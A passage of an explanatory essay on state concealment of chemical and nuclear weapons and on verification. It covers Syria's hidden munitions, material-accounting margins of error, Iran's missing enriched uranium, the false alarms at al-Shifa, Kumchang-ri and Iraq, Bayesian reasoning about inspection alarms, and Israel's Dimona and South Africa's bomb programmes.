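The munitions were empty, however. Syria said so when it amended its declaration in June, and in September the American representative told the Security Council that they were empty M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets. The convention still counts them as chemical weapons, in a category for unfilled munitions and related equipment. Finding them proved that Assad had kept the means to deliver sarin and some of what he needed to make it, but not that he had kept a large stock of finished agent. With the ingredients, the mixing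 equipment and the bombs, he may have been able to make sarin when he needed it instead of storing it. The Soviet Union had similarly kept biological weapons plants on standby.

Abdulghany regards the finds as proof that the 2013 declaration was a "deliberate fraud". They are hard to explain as bookkeeping errors, since Assad's government had spent a decade answering questions about this kind of omission. But they cannot show which officials knew. Prosecutors will need the documents or the suspects' testimony to establish that, and the OPCW was still analysing the documents when it reported the finds.

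Syria's amended declaration added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, the empty munitions, and the two places where it was now storing what the teams had found. *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (The Algemeiner, 2026) and *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026) describe the first steps towards destroying them. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) and *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), both from Syria's state news agency, cover events up to November.

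| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **May** | Teams find more than 70 bombs and rockets, by Syria's count |
| **June** | Syria adds the finds to its declaration |
| **July** | The OPCW's Executive Council approves a destruction plan and restores Syria's rights |
| **August** | Inspectors verify the destruction of 42 bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria since 2014 |
| **Early November** | Inspectors identify more equipment that they think Syria used to make or deliver chemical weapons |
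| **23 November** | Syria announces that it has destroyed a first chemical rocket, with the OPCW verifying |

### Would pressure have worked without a new government?

Nanar Hawach, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told Arab News that a change of government exposed the weapons after "a decade of red lines, sanctions and strikes" had failed to do so. Hawach thinks the new leaders are cooperating to get sanctions relief and international acceptance, not because outside enforcement succeeded.

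This is right about the munitions but a little unfair to the inspectors, who obtained 20 amendments to the declaration from a hostile government and kept a record of what it failed to explain. That record also made it harder for Assad's supporters to claim that Syria had fully disarmed. Still, for more than a decade, inspectors could say that the declaration was incomplete but could not search the places that mattered. The same change of government also led the IAEA to the fuel for Syria's secret reactor, which its inspectors had been unable to find since 2008.

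Since Assad's fall, there is still no complete list of what he had hidden. France's representative told the Security Council in June that the discoveries were "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of the programme. In an interview quoted in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026), Katoub said he did not believe Syria would be able to produce "a 100-percent accurate declaration", partly because Israeli air strikes and the fighting in the region had complicated the search.

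## Are hidden stocks harder to find than hidden factories?

Hidden stocks are usually harder to find than hidden factories. A factory has to keep buying materials, using power, getting rid of waste and employing people, and any of these can attract attention, while a finished weapon can sit in a shed. Assad's empty bombs and rockets, for example, stayed hidden for more than 12 years after Syria should have declared them. But the owner of a hidden stock also has to hide the records of making or buying the weapons and keep everyone who knows about them quiet.

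*Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, part of a 2005 US National Academies study, estimates how many nuclear weapons different states could hide. It assumes that states have agreed to declare all their weapons and bomb material and let inspectors check.

### What a store gives away

A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of nuclear weapons. Satellites can easily spot purpose-built bunkers, but a cheating state would probably choose something like a warehouse on an industrial site, with little visible security. Detectors would have to come within about 100 metres to pick up the radiation, and shielding would shorten that distance. Bomb material needs almost no maintenance. Complete weapons need new batteries and other parts from time to time, but a few technicians could do this work without attracting attention. The state could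 move the weapons in ordinary commercial vans.

Production is much harder to disguise, at least for plutonium. To make enough for about ten bombs a year, a state would need a reactor that gave off roughly 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city. Infrared sensors on satellites could detect that heat. The plant that extracted the plutonium would release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that air samplers could pick up more than 100 kilometres away.

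A centrifuge plant is closer to a hidden stockpile in how hard it is to find. For the same number of bombs, it would need about 10,000 machines but only about 300 kilowatts of power, no more than many large commercial buildings use. An IAEA study in 1999 estimated that a plant making one bomb's worth of uranium a year would release at most a gram of it into the air. A network of 26 sampling stations could detect such a release in only a tiny part of the Middle East.

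The National Academies still thought that a hidden production programme would very probably be discovered. Even with centrifuges, a state would need tonnes of natural uranium and at least several hundred workers. American intelligence had also noticed every known nuclear weapons programme relatively early, but this record is only partly reassuring because it leaves out any programme that nobody noticed. The Academies also counted Iraq as a success because American aircraft had destroyed key sites in 1991, although those who planned the strikes had not known what Tarmiya was for. North Korea's centrifuge hall at Yongbyon is a later counterexample, but North Korea had expelled inspectors, so it was not a test of the agreement the Academies had in mind.

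### Records and witnesses

A state that hides weapons has to make its old records fit its false declaration. The number of weapons it assembled, minus the number it took apart or used in tests, should equal the number it declares. To hide some, it must pretend either that it never built them or that it got rid of them earlier.

Forensic laboratories can often detect recent changes to old paper records. Inspectors can also look for suspiciously regular production figures, or compare the records with old satellite images. A photograph of weapons leaving a plant in a month when the records show no activity would cast doubt on the records. But governments lose and destroy paper, and electronic records may be impossible to authenticate.

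In a graphite reactor, neutrons gradually change the isotopes of impurities in the graphite, such as titanium. By measuring these changes, scientists can estimate how much plutonium the reactor made in its lifetime, reportedly to within about 2 per cent. But American graphite reactors reportedly made 76 tonnes, and 2 per cent of that is about 1.5 tonnes, which is enough for about 190 bombs if each needs 8 kilograms, the amount the IAEA considers sufficient.

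The National Academies considered an informant the surest way to find a hidden store. They noted a proposal to make states pass laws that require people to report violations to an international body and give immunity to those who do. Governments can also offer money. The United States recently offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). But a store needs far fewer people than a factory, so there are fewer potential informants.

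A hidden weapon also becomes much harder to deny once its owner uses it, as Assad found after his forces' sarin attacks, but by then it is too late to prevent that use.

### The margin of error

Even an honest state's material balance rarely adds up exactly, because every figure in it contains errors. A small hidden stock can look just like one of these errors.

Suppose a state's records show it acquired a million identical items, such as AI chips, and that this total is accurate to within 1 per cent. Inspectors count 990,000. The other 10,000 could be in a secret warehouse, or they might never have existed. Counting again would not settle which, because the uncertainty is in the records.

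The 1 per cent here must apply to the total, not to each entry. If clerks wrongly added or left out one item in every hundred, and made both mistakes equally often, the errors would nearly cancel and the total would typically be wrong by only about 100 items. Large discrepancies come from mistakes that mostly go the same way, such as a factory overstating its output every month.

It would still be risky for a state to hide as much as the whole margin of error. The National Academies give the example of a state with 100 tonnes of bomb material, which inspectors can estimate to within 2 tonnes with 95 per cent confidence. The inspectors raise the alarm if the state declares over 2 tonnes less than their estimate. If their errors follow a bell curve, the chance that a hidden stock of d tonnes escapes notice is:

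P = Φ((2 − d) ÷ 1.02)

Here 1.02 is the standard deviation of the estimate in tonnes, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a particular value. The National Academies give the result for 0.4 tonnes, and the same formula gives the others:

| Hidden material | Chance of escaping notice |
|---|---|
| None | 97.5% |
| 0.4 tonnes | 94% |
| 1 tonne | 84% |
| 2 tonnes | 50% |
| 4 tonnes | 2.5% |

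An honest state would set off a false alarm 2.5 per cent of the time, and hiding 0.4 tonnes would add little to that risk. A state that hid the full 2 tonnes would have an even chance of setting off the alarm. By the same calculation, the state with a million items could be fairly confident of hiding 2,000, but would have only an even chance of hiding 10,000.

In practice, a state would not know beforehand how accurate the inspectors' estimate would be, and inspectors who already had reasons to distrust the state would take a smaller gap more seriously. On the other hand, the formula assumes the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the National Academies considered some bias inevitable.

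The United States has a similar gap in its accounts. Officially, it produced or acquired 2.8 tonnes more plutonium than it can find in its stocks or explain through nuclear tests, waste and other losses. That is about 2.5 per cent of the plutonium it produced, and enough for 350 bombs at 8 kilograms each. The National Academies blame poor measurements and records, including overestimates of what reactors made and underestimates of what went into waste. This is plausible, but a foreign inspector could not rule out a secret store from the accounts alone. UNSCOM had a much easier case to make at Al Hakam, where more than two-fifths of a shipment was missing.

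South Africa shows how small the uncertainty about a stockpile can get when a government cooperates. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and gave the IAEA a history of the programme in 1993. Inspectors could visit any relevant site and interview former staff. They used the enrichment plant's original records to recalculate its output for each day of operation, and tested samples of its leftover uranium. The IAEA found no sign of hidden material, with an uncertainty of less than 25 kilograms, or about 5 per cent of the declared highly enriched uranium. Although the programme was small, this uncertainty amounted to nearly enough uranium for a bomb.

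### How much could each country hide?

The countries with the most bomb material can hide the most, because the margin of error grows with the size of the stock. The National Academies judged that inspectors could not expect to get this margin below about 2 per cent for plutonium and 4 per cent for highly enriched uranium. They applied these percentages to estimates of each country's stocks from 2004. In this table, a bomb's worth is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

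| | Margin of error, in bombs' worth | Weapons the state could hide |
|---|---|---|
| **Russia** | 2,000 | several hundred |
| **United States** | 1,400 | several hundred |
| **France** | 60 | one or two dozen |
| **Britain** | 50 | one or two dozen |
| **China** | 40 | one or two dozen |
| **Pakistan** | 2 | at most one or two |
| **Israel** | 1 | at most one or two |
| **India** | 1 | at most one or two |

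The last column is smaller for most countries because a state can be confident of hiding only about a fifth of the margin. The specialists also allowed for experienced bomb-makers needing less material per weapon than the IAEA assumes.

These estimates cover what a state could hide from material accounting alone, so an informant or a forged record could still expose a smaller stock. But they also assume that inspectors have seen the state's records and stocks. Without that access, the National Academies put the uncertainty about Russia's arsenal at several thousand weapons. The Academies thought that even with full inspections, it might take decades to rule out a significant hidden stock.

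Inspectors would also need to know how much material each declared weapon contains, which governments keep secret. Suppose a state has made 500 kilograms of plutonium and declares that all of it is in 100 weapons. If each weapon actually contains 4 kilograms, the state has 100 kilograms left over, enough for another 25 weapons.

A few hundred hidden warheads would matter little while Russia and the United States openly have thousands, but they would matter far more if both countries had agreed to keep only a few dozen.

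### Iran's unverified uranium

Iran's highly enriched uranium began as a declared stock, which inspectors checked regularly until 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA estimated in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on the day the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, according to the IAEA's June 2026 report. The agency estimated the rest from information Iran provided and the past output of its plants.

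If all of the uranium was 60 per cent enriched, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. With further enrichment, that would be enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's yardstick, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Iran stored it as uranium hexafluoride, which would take up about 130 litres as a solid, less than a bath holds. Storing it would take more room than that, because operators must divide it among separate containers to avoid a chain reaction.

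The IAEA therefore knows very accurately how much there was, but no longer knows where it is or how much survived. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the agency that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. In September 2025 the two men signed an agreement on resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled it in November.

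In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. Iran replied that the tunnels had come under illegal attack. Later that month, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran again. In March Grossi said the agency believed that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

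Inspectors still had not seen the uranium in November 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran says it cannot discuss new inspections while the American president is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites, but the IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran has also asked the IAEA to keep information about the programme confidential, which is reasonable given that its nuclear sites have been bombed twice.

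The stock would also make a secret factory easier to hide. Enriching uranium from 60 per cent to weapon grade takes only one or two per cent of the work needed to get there from natural uranium, so a small plant would be enough. The day before the attacks, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to go there on 13 June 2025, but the bombing stopped them. Reuters reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material. The agency has also been unable to monitor Iran's production of centrifuges since February 2021.

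If inspectors do return, Iran could blame any shortfall on the bombing. It might hand over 400 kilograms, for example, and say the attacks had destroyed the rest. The missing 41 kilograms would contain almost 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about one bomb's worth. Inspectors could look for traces in the rubble, but they could not tell from those whether all 41 kilograms had been there.

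## When were hidden weapons reported that did not exist?

In 1998, the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan and suspected North Korea of digging tunnels to house a secret reactor. In 2003, it invaded Iraq. Each time, American officials thought they had found a hidden weapons programme. They were wrong about North Korea's tunnels and Iraq, and probably wrong about the factory.

### Al-Shifa

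On 7 August 1998 the terrorist group al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan belonging to the group's leader, Osama bin Laden, and at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. About 13 missiles hit the factory and killed its night watchman, according to Zill's *The Controversial U.S. Retaliatory Missile Strikes*.

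The main evidence against the factory was a single soil sample. An agent working for the CIA had collected it near the site, and a laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. The CIA said EMPTA had no commercial use anywhere. American officials also believed the factory belonged to Sudan's Military Industrial Corporation, a state body in which bin Laden had a financial interest.

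Some officials had doubts before the strike. Mary McCarthy, who oversaw intelligence programmes at the White House, asked for "much better intelligence on this facility", according to the 9/11 Commission, which investigated al-Qaeda's 2001 attacks on the United States. White House counterterrorism staff were almost certain that bin Laden could get the nerve agent VX from a plant in Sudan. Senior State Department officials thought they had reached a similar view independently, but both groups probably relied on the same report. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, told the commission he had considered what might happen if the United States spared the factory and nerve gas was used in the New York subway two weeks later.

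Much of the public case was discredited within days. The factory supplied 50 to 60 per cent of Sudan's medicines, including drugs for malaria and tuberculosis, but officials had said that it sold none. Zill traces the claim to an internet search. The CIA knew that the factory made medicines, but Berger and the cabinet did not. The factory also no longer belonged to the state, if it ever had. The Independent reported that a businessman, Salah Idris, had bought it earlier that year. Kroll, a private investigation firm, found no solid financial link between Idris and bin Laden.

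A working medicine factory can still be a cover for weapons, as Biopreparat's were, so the soil sample mattered more than evidence that the factory made medicine. Idris paid for European laboratories to test samples from the ruins. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that they found neither EMPTA nor EMPA, the substance EMPTA breaks down into. When one laboratory added EMPTA to Sudanese soil, less than 2 per cent was left after five days. EMPA probably lasts for years, so if the factory had spilled EMPTA, the laboratories should have found EMPA. The experiment also makes the CIA's result harder to explain, because its laboratory reportedly tested the sample a month after the agent collected it.

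Idris had an interest in the outcome, but the United States would not let an independent laboratory test the US sample and rejected Sudan's call for a UN investigation, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report*. Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so no member could demand a challenge inspection there. Human Rights Watch (1998) also noted that the sample showed only that EMPTA had been present months before the strike.

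Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who worked on the National Security Council staff in 1998, defended the strike in The New York Review of Books in December 2001. They cited testimony by Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, that the group was helping Sudan's government make chemical weapons at another site a few miles away. They accepted that the United States might have hit the wrong target, but thought it more likely that both sites were involved. But al-Fadl was repeating what others had told him on a visit in 1993 or early 1994.

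Benjamin and Simon also quote Paul Pillar, a former deputy head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center. He noted that samples from other suspicious sites in Sudan did not contain EMPTA, which makes a simple laboratory error less likely. But he wrote that the intelligence did not show what part, if any, al-Shifa had played in making VX.

The factory probably made only medicines, although nobody has proved that the CIA's result was wrong. The 9/11 Commission said that no independent evidence had emerged to support the result. American courts never examined the facts, because when the owners sued for $50 million, an appeals court ruled in 2009 that the strike was a political question that judges could not review, according to JURIST's *DC Circuit dismisses suit against US for 1998 executive order* (2009).

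This is weak evidence about what Sudan did later. In September 2026, newspapers described documents and videos that appear to show its army making chlorine weapons for the country's civil war, according to Semafor's *New dossier sheds light on Sudan chemical weapons allegations* (2026).

### Kumchang-ri

Three days before the strike on al-Shifa, the New York Times reported that American spy satellites had photographed thousands of North Koreans digging into a mountainside. Unnamed officials said intelligence analysts believed North Korea would build a reactor there, along with a plant to extract plutonium from its fuel. The US Defense Department denied that the story was accurate, but the press largely ignored the denial, according to the Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Underground Construction*.

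A new reactor of this kind would have broken the 1994 Agreed Framework, under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium plants. The analysts were suspicious mainly because of what they could see from above. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* explains that workers had removed enough soil to make room for a reactor, and that nearby dams and a pipeline could have been part of a cooling system. South Korean reports also described high-voltage cables and a large military guard. That October, a South Korean opposition politician said that this site and another nearby would soon help North Korea make eight to ten nuclear weapons a year, according to FAS's *Kumchangni*.

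North Korea said the tunnels were for storing food, and asked for $300 million to let Americans see them. In March 1999 it agreed to a visit without the fee. The United States promised a project to help North Korea grow potatoes and kept sending food aid, which it insisted was purely humanitarian. NTI values the food North Korea received after the inspection at about $300 million.

Fourteen Americans visited the site from 20 to 22 May. They measured and filmed the tunnels, crossing them several times to make sure they had missed nothing. According to the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), most of the tunnels were still bare rock, and there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The State Department concluded that the size and layout were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly suited to a plant for extracting plutonium, though North Korea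 could adapt the site with substantial work. A second team found it unchanged in May 2000, according to the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

Satellites had shown more vehicles and people at the site before the visit, so sceptics suspected that North Korea had moved equipment out, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. North Korea could have trucked away machinery, but it could not have changed the shape of the tunnels or put back the rough rock. Doubts about North Korea's plans were harder to dismiss, because an unfinished cavern reveals little about what its builders wanted to put in it.

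The visit cleared only one site. The Americans were looking for plutonium in that mountain, but North Korea was already working on uranium enrichment elsewhere with A. Q. Khan's help. Still, they settled the question about the site with tape measures and cameras, whereas they destroyed the building at al-Shifa before anyone could inspect it.

### Iraq in 2003

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. By 2002, American and British leaders were saying that Iraq had kept chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Inspectors returned that November with wider powers under a new Security Council resolution. Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA when it uncovered the calutrons, led UNMOVIC. The IAEA, now under Mohamed ElBaradei, handled the nuclear inspections. The inspectors had less than four months before the United States and its allies invaded.

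#### Tubes, letters and trucks

Iraq had been trying to import large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres wide, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges. The suspicion was reasonable because the UN's monitoring plan for Iraq listed such tubes as possible centrifuge rotors. But specialists at the US Energy Department rejected the idea, according to The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a 'Curveball'*.

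Iraq said that the tubes were for artillery rockets. The IAEA asked a team of centrifuge manufacturing experts to investigate, and Iraq gave it design documents, purchase records and the minutes of committee meetings. According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, ElBaradei's March 2003 report to the Security Council, Iraqi engineers had set the original specifications before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets that they wanted to copy. Committees later tightened the specifications to make the rockets work better. ElBaradei said that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

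After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group also decided that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. The former head of Iraq's centrifuge programme told investigators that he would have hesitated "a million times" before trying to change the size of a centrifuge. Some details still bothered the investigators. Iraq kept trying to buy high-quality tubes abroad even as it accepted lower-quality, locally made ones for the same rockets, which the group attributed partly to bureaucratic momentum.

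Several governments also gave the IAEA documents about a deal for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger between 1999 and 2001. The agency compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with letters from Niger's government and concluded that they were "not authentic". The deal may have seemed plausible because Iraq had bought uranium from Niger in 1981 and had not told the IAEA about one of the purchases. The Iraq Survey Group found only one offer of uranium to Iraq after 1991, from a Ugandan businessman, and Iraq's embassy in Nairobi turned it down.

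The main source for American claims about Iraq's biological weapons was an Iraqi informant codenamed Curveball, who described laboratories mounted on vehicles. A CIA officer recalled warning the agency's director, George Tenet, by phone not to rely on Curveball. Tenet supposedly replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted, but Tenet did not remember any warning, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

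UNMOVIC's inspectors looked for the reported mobile laboratories and for places where they could connect to water and power, but found neither. Iraq denied having any such laboratories and supplied photographs of ordinary vehicles that might have been mistaken for them.

#### Almost a thousand inspections

Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the IAEA carried out 237 at 148. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, these included 115 visits to sites that neither agency had inspected before. UNMOVIC gave Iraq no warning of its visits and reported that it got in promptly (UNMOVIC, 2003).

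The inspectors did find some violations. UNMOVIC ruled that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the UN allowed, and watched Iraq destroy about 70 of the missiles. It also found 231 banned missile engines, although Iraq had declared importing only 131. Inspectors found 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons, and Iraq then reported four more. At one site they found about half a litre of an ingredient for mustard agent.

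So Iraq's declarations were still unreliable, but none of this amounted to a hidden programme. In his last briefing to the Security Council, Blix said inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned weapons programmes (United Nations, *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes*, 2003).

The Iraq Survey Group had many more people to question and no Iraqi government to obstruct it. It concluded that Saddam Hussein ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and it found no concerted effort to restart it. But it also found that he wanted to keep the scientists' expertise, and that several senior Iraqis assumed he would restart the programme once UN sanctions ended. American intelligence was wrong about what Iraq was doing, though it may have been partly right about Saddam's intentions.

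#### What Iraq destroyed in 1991

There was little to find in Iraq because the government had destroyed most of the evidence itself. In the summer of 1991 it secretly got rid of weapons that it should have declared and handed over to inspectors. Officials kept few records, and for years Iraq denied having had some of the weapons at all, so it could not prove that they were gone when it finally wanted to.

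Iraq said it had filled 157 R-400 bombs with biological agents and destroyed them all in 1991. UNSCOM dug up the remains of 24 at the burial site. In early 2003 Iraqi workers excavated another 104 there while UNMOVIC watched, and two of those still contained liquid that tested positive for anthrax. That left 29 bombs unaccounted for. Iraq's account was clearly true for most of the bombs, but inspectors could not tell from broken casings how much agent Iraq had made or how much it had poured away.

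UNMOVIC, like UNSCOM before it, therefore could not close the material balance. It said it needed documents, witnesses or physical remains. Inspectors asked for private interviews with 54 Iraqi scientists and got 14. The inspectors left Iraq before they could speak to scientists who had helped destroy the anthrax, and Blix warned that fear of the regime made any interview hard to trust.

In February 2003, Blix told the Security Council that the missing items might not exist, but that Iraq still had to provide evidence. In June, he said nobody should "jump to the conclusion that something exists just because it is unaccounted for". These positions are consistent, but a government that wants a simple answer can easily quote only one.

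#### Why nobody believed Iraq

Iraq had hidden its calutrons and then its biological plant, and had admitted to each only under pressure, so its denials meant little by 2002. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders were trapped, because revealing more about the old programmes gave other governments a new reason to keep sanctions, while revealing nothing left the sanctions in place.

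Iraq's leaders also had trouble controlling their own officials. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, Iraqis kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. The former head of the centrifuge programme, for example, kept banned documents and parts, apparently against the regime's orders. If an inspector had found them in 2002, he or she could reasonably have taken them for part of an active programme.

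Ordinary tidying could also look suspicious. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Security Council evidence that Iraq was cleaning up sites before inspections. The clean-up at Tuwaitha in 1991 had been a real sign of guilt. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, records Blix's reply that this time the evidence could have another explanation.

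#### What the inquiries blamed

President Bush appointed a commission to investigate the American intelligence failure. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) found that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It said they had collected little good information, analysed it badly, and failed to explain how much they were assuming. The president's daily intelligence briefings had made this worse by using dramatic headlines and repeating doubtful claims.

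The commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. It also found that the administration had not pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but it did not judge whether officials had exaggerated those conclusions in public, according to Time's *No Holds Barred*. Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that nobody could tell whether the commission's remedies, which included having policymakers push the agencies harder, were right without examining White House pressure.

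British inquiries reached similar conclusions. In 2004 a review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, criticised weak sources and said the government's published dossier went to the limit of what the intelligence supported, but found no deliberate distortion. In 2016 Sir John Chilcot, who chaired the Iraq Inquiry, concluded that ministers had presented the threat with more certainty than the intelligence justified. He also criticised the agencies for not questioning their belief that Iraq still had the weapons.

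Weak sources and shared assumptions explain the agencies' mistakes fairly well, but political pressure better explains how confidently leaders repeated them. It is less clear how much any of this affected the decision to invade. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides scholars into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, better intelligence might not have prevented the war.

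### How much does an alarm prove?

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, shows how much an alarm should change the estimated probability of a hidden programme. The calculation uses three numbers: the probability before the alarm (the prior), the share of real programmes that set off an alarm (the hit rate), and the share of innocent states that set one off (the false alarm rate).

Suppose that 10 out of 100 states have a hidden programme. With a hit rate of 80 per cent, eight of them set off an alarm. If the false alarm rate is 10 per cent, nine of the 90 innocent states do too. Only eight of the 17 alarms are real, so an alarm means a 47 per cent chance of a programme. As a formula, with p for the prior, h for the hit rate and f for the false alarm rate:

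P(programme, given an alarm) = p·h ÷ [p·h + (1 − p)·f] = 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09) ≈ 0.47

The chance that an alarm means a state has a programme is lower than the roughly 80 per cent many people would guess, because far more states are innocent than guilty. People who guess 80 per cent are confusing this with the chance that a programme sets off an alarm.

The same reasoning works for a search that finds nothing. Suppose 20 out of 100 states have a programme, and inspectors search all 100 and find 70 per cent of the programmes. They find 14 and miss six. If they never mistake an innocent site for a weapons plant, they also find nothing in the other 80 states. Six of the 86 states where they found nothing therefore have a programme, so finding nothing cuts the probability that a state has one from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent.

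The prior makes a large difference to both results:

| Probability beforehand | After an alarm | After a search that finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 3% |
| 20% | 67% | 7% |
| 50% | 89% | 23% |
| 90% | 99% | 73% |

These numbers are illustrations, but they help explain the argument over Iraq. Someone who thought in 2002 that Iraq was 90 per cent likely to have a hidden programme could see inspectors find nothing and still think it 73 per cent likely. Someone who started at 20 per cent would have considered it nearly settled that there was no programme. Iraq's past lies were a good reason to start with a high estimate, but no evidence could have changed the mind of someone who started at 100 per cent.

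The hit rate also depends on what inspectors are looking for. In almost a thousand inspections, UNMOVIC and the IAEA had a good chance of finding a centrifuge plant, but much less chance of finding a few crates of old shells. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that such shells exist, and a search would find them only 20 per cent of the time if they do. Finding nothing then lowers the chance that they exist only to about 17 per cent.

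Two alarms can make a strong case, but only if they are independent. With the 10 per cent prior, two independent alarms raise the probability to 88 per cent. If both come from the same source, the probability stays at 47 per cent. In the al-Shifa case, White House and State Department officials probably made the mistake of treating what seems to have been one report as two.

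## How often has concealment worked, and for how long?

A government that hides a weapons programme can succeed in three senses. Outsiders may never suspect the programme, may suspect it for years without being able to prove it, or may prove it only after it has given the government what it wanted.

Complete secrecy is rare among the known cases, but only because a programme that nobody ever suspected would not be among them. Iraq came close with its calutrons, which hardly anyone suspected for nine years. In Syria, by contrast, inspectors doubted the government's declaration from 2014, but they did not recover the hidden bombs and rockets until 2026. By then Assad's forces had dropped sarin in bombs of the same type, so the concealment had served its purpose.

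A state can withstand suspicion more easily than proof, partly because some past suspicions were wrong and it can always claim that this one is too.

Israel, South Africa and the Soviet Union are three more cases. Israel and South Africa both hid their nuclear weapons work from governments that wanted to stop it, so they are useful evidence about how long such a secret can last. Neither was breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Israel never joined it and South Africa joined only after dismantling its bombs.

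### Dimona

Israel and France secretly agreed in 1957 to build a nuclear complex near Dimona, in the Negev desert. According to Cohen and Burr (2015), the American government first heard about the complex in the summer of 1960, when an American corporate official told diplomats in Tel Aviv about it. That December the Israeli prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, told parliament that Dimona was a research reactor for peaceful purposes.

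The complex also included a six-storey underground plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel. American teams visited Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969 and never found the plant. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* describes how the staff spent weeks before each visit hiding the plant and disguising other parts of the site. Dimona's director told the 1965 team that the used fuel would probably go back to France, but Israel kept it and extracted the plutonium. In late April 1967, another team reported that no such plant was "in existence or under construction". About a month later, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices, using plutonium from Dimona. Outsiders did not learn of the assembly until 2017, when a participant's testimony appeared after his death.

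The visitors had several warnings. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, describe an American report from December 1960 that correctly included the plutonium plant, but every later estimate they know of treated the matter as unsettled until the late 1960s. In January 1965 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told American diplomats he was nearly certain Israel had begun a weapons project, according to the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020). In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence bureau passed on a claim from sources in Tel Aviv that the plant was at Dimona and was finished or nearly finished. It is not clear whether the April team knew about this claim.

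French officials publicly acknowledged the plant in 1986, after revelations by Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

The visits show that a host can fool specialists, at least when they come about once a year and the site has weeks to prepare. But the Americans may not have tried as hard as they could. According to MIT News' *How countries go nuclear*, the political scientist Vipin Narang thinks Israel was able to finish its weapons partly because the United States tacitly supported it.

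### South Africa

In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, De Klerk (1993) told parliament that South Africa had decided in 1974 to build nuclear weapons. The government planned seven bombs, finished six, and told only the ministers who needed to know. If the country came under serious threat, its leaders intended to reveal the bombs privately to a power such as the United States, hoping to persuade it to intervene.

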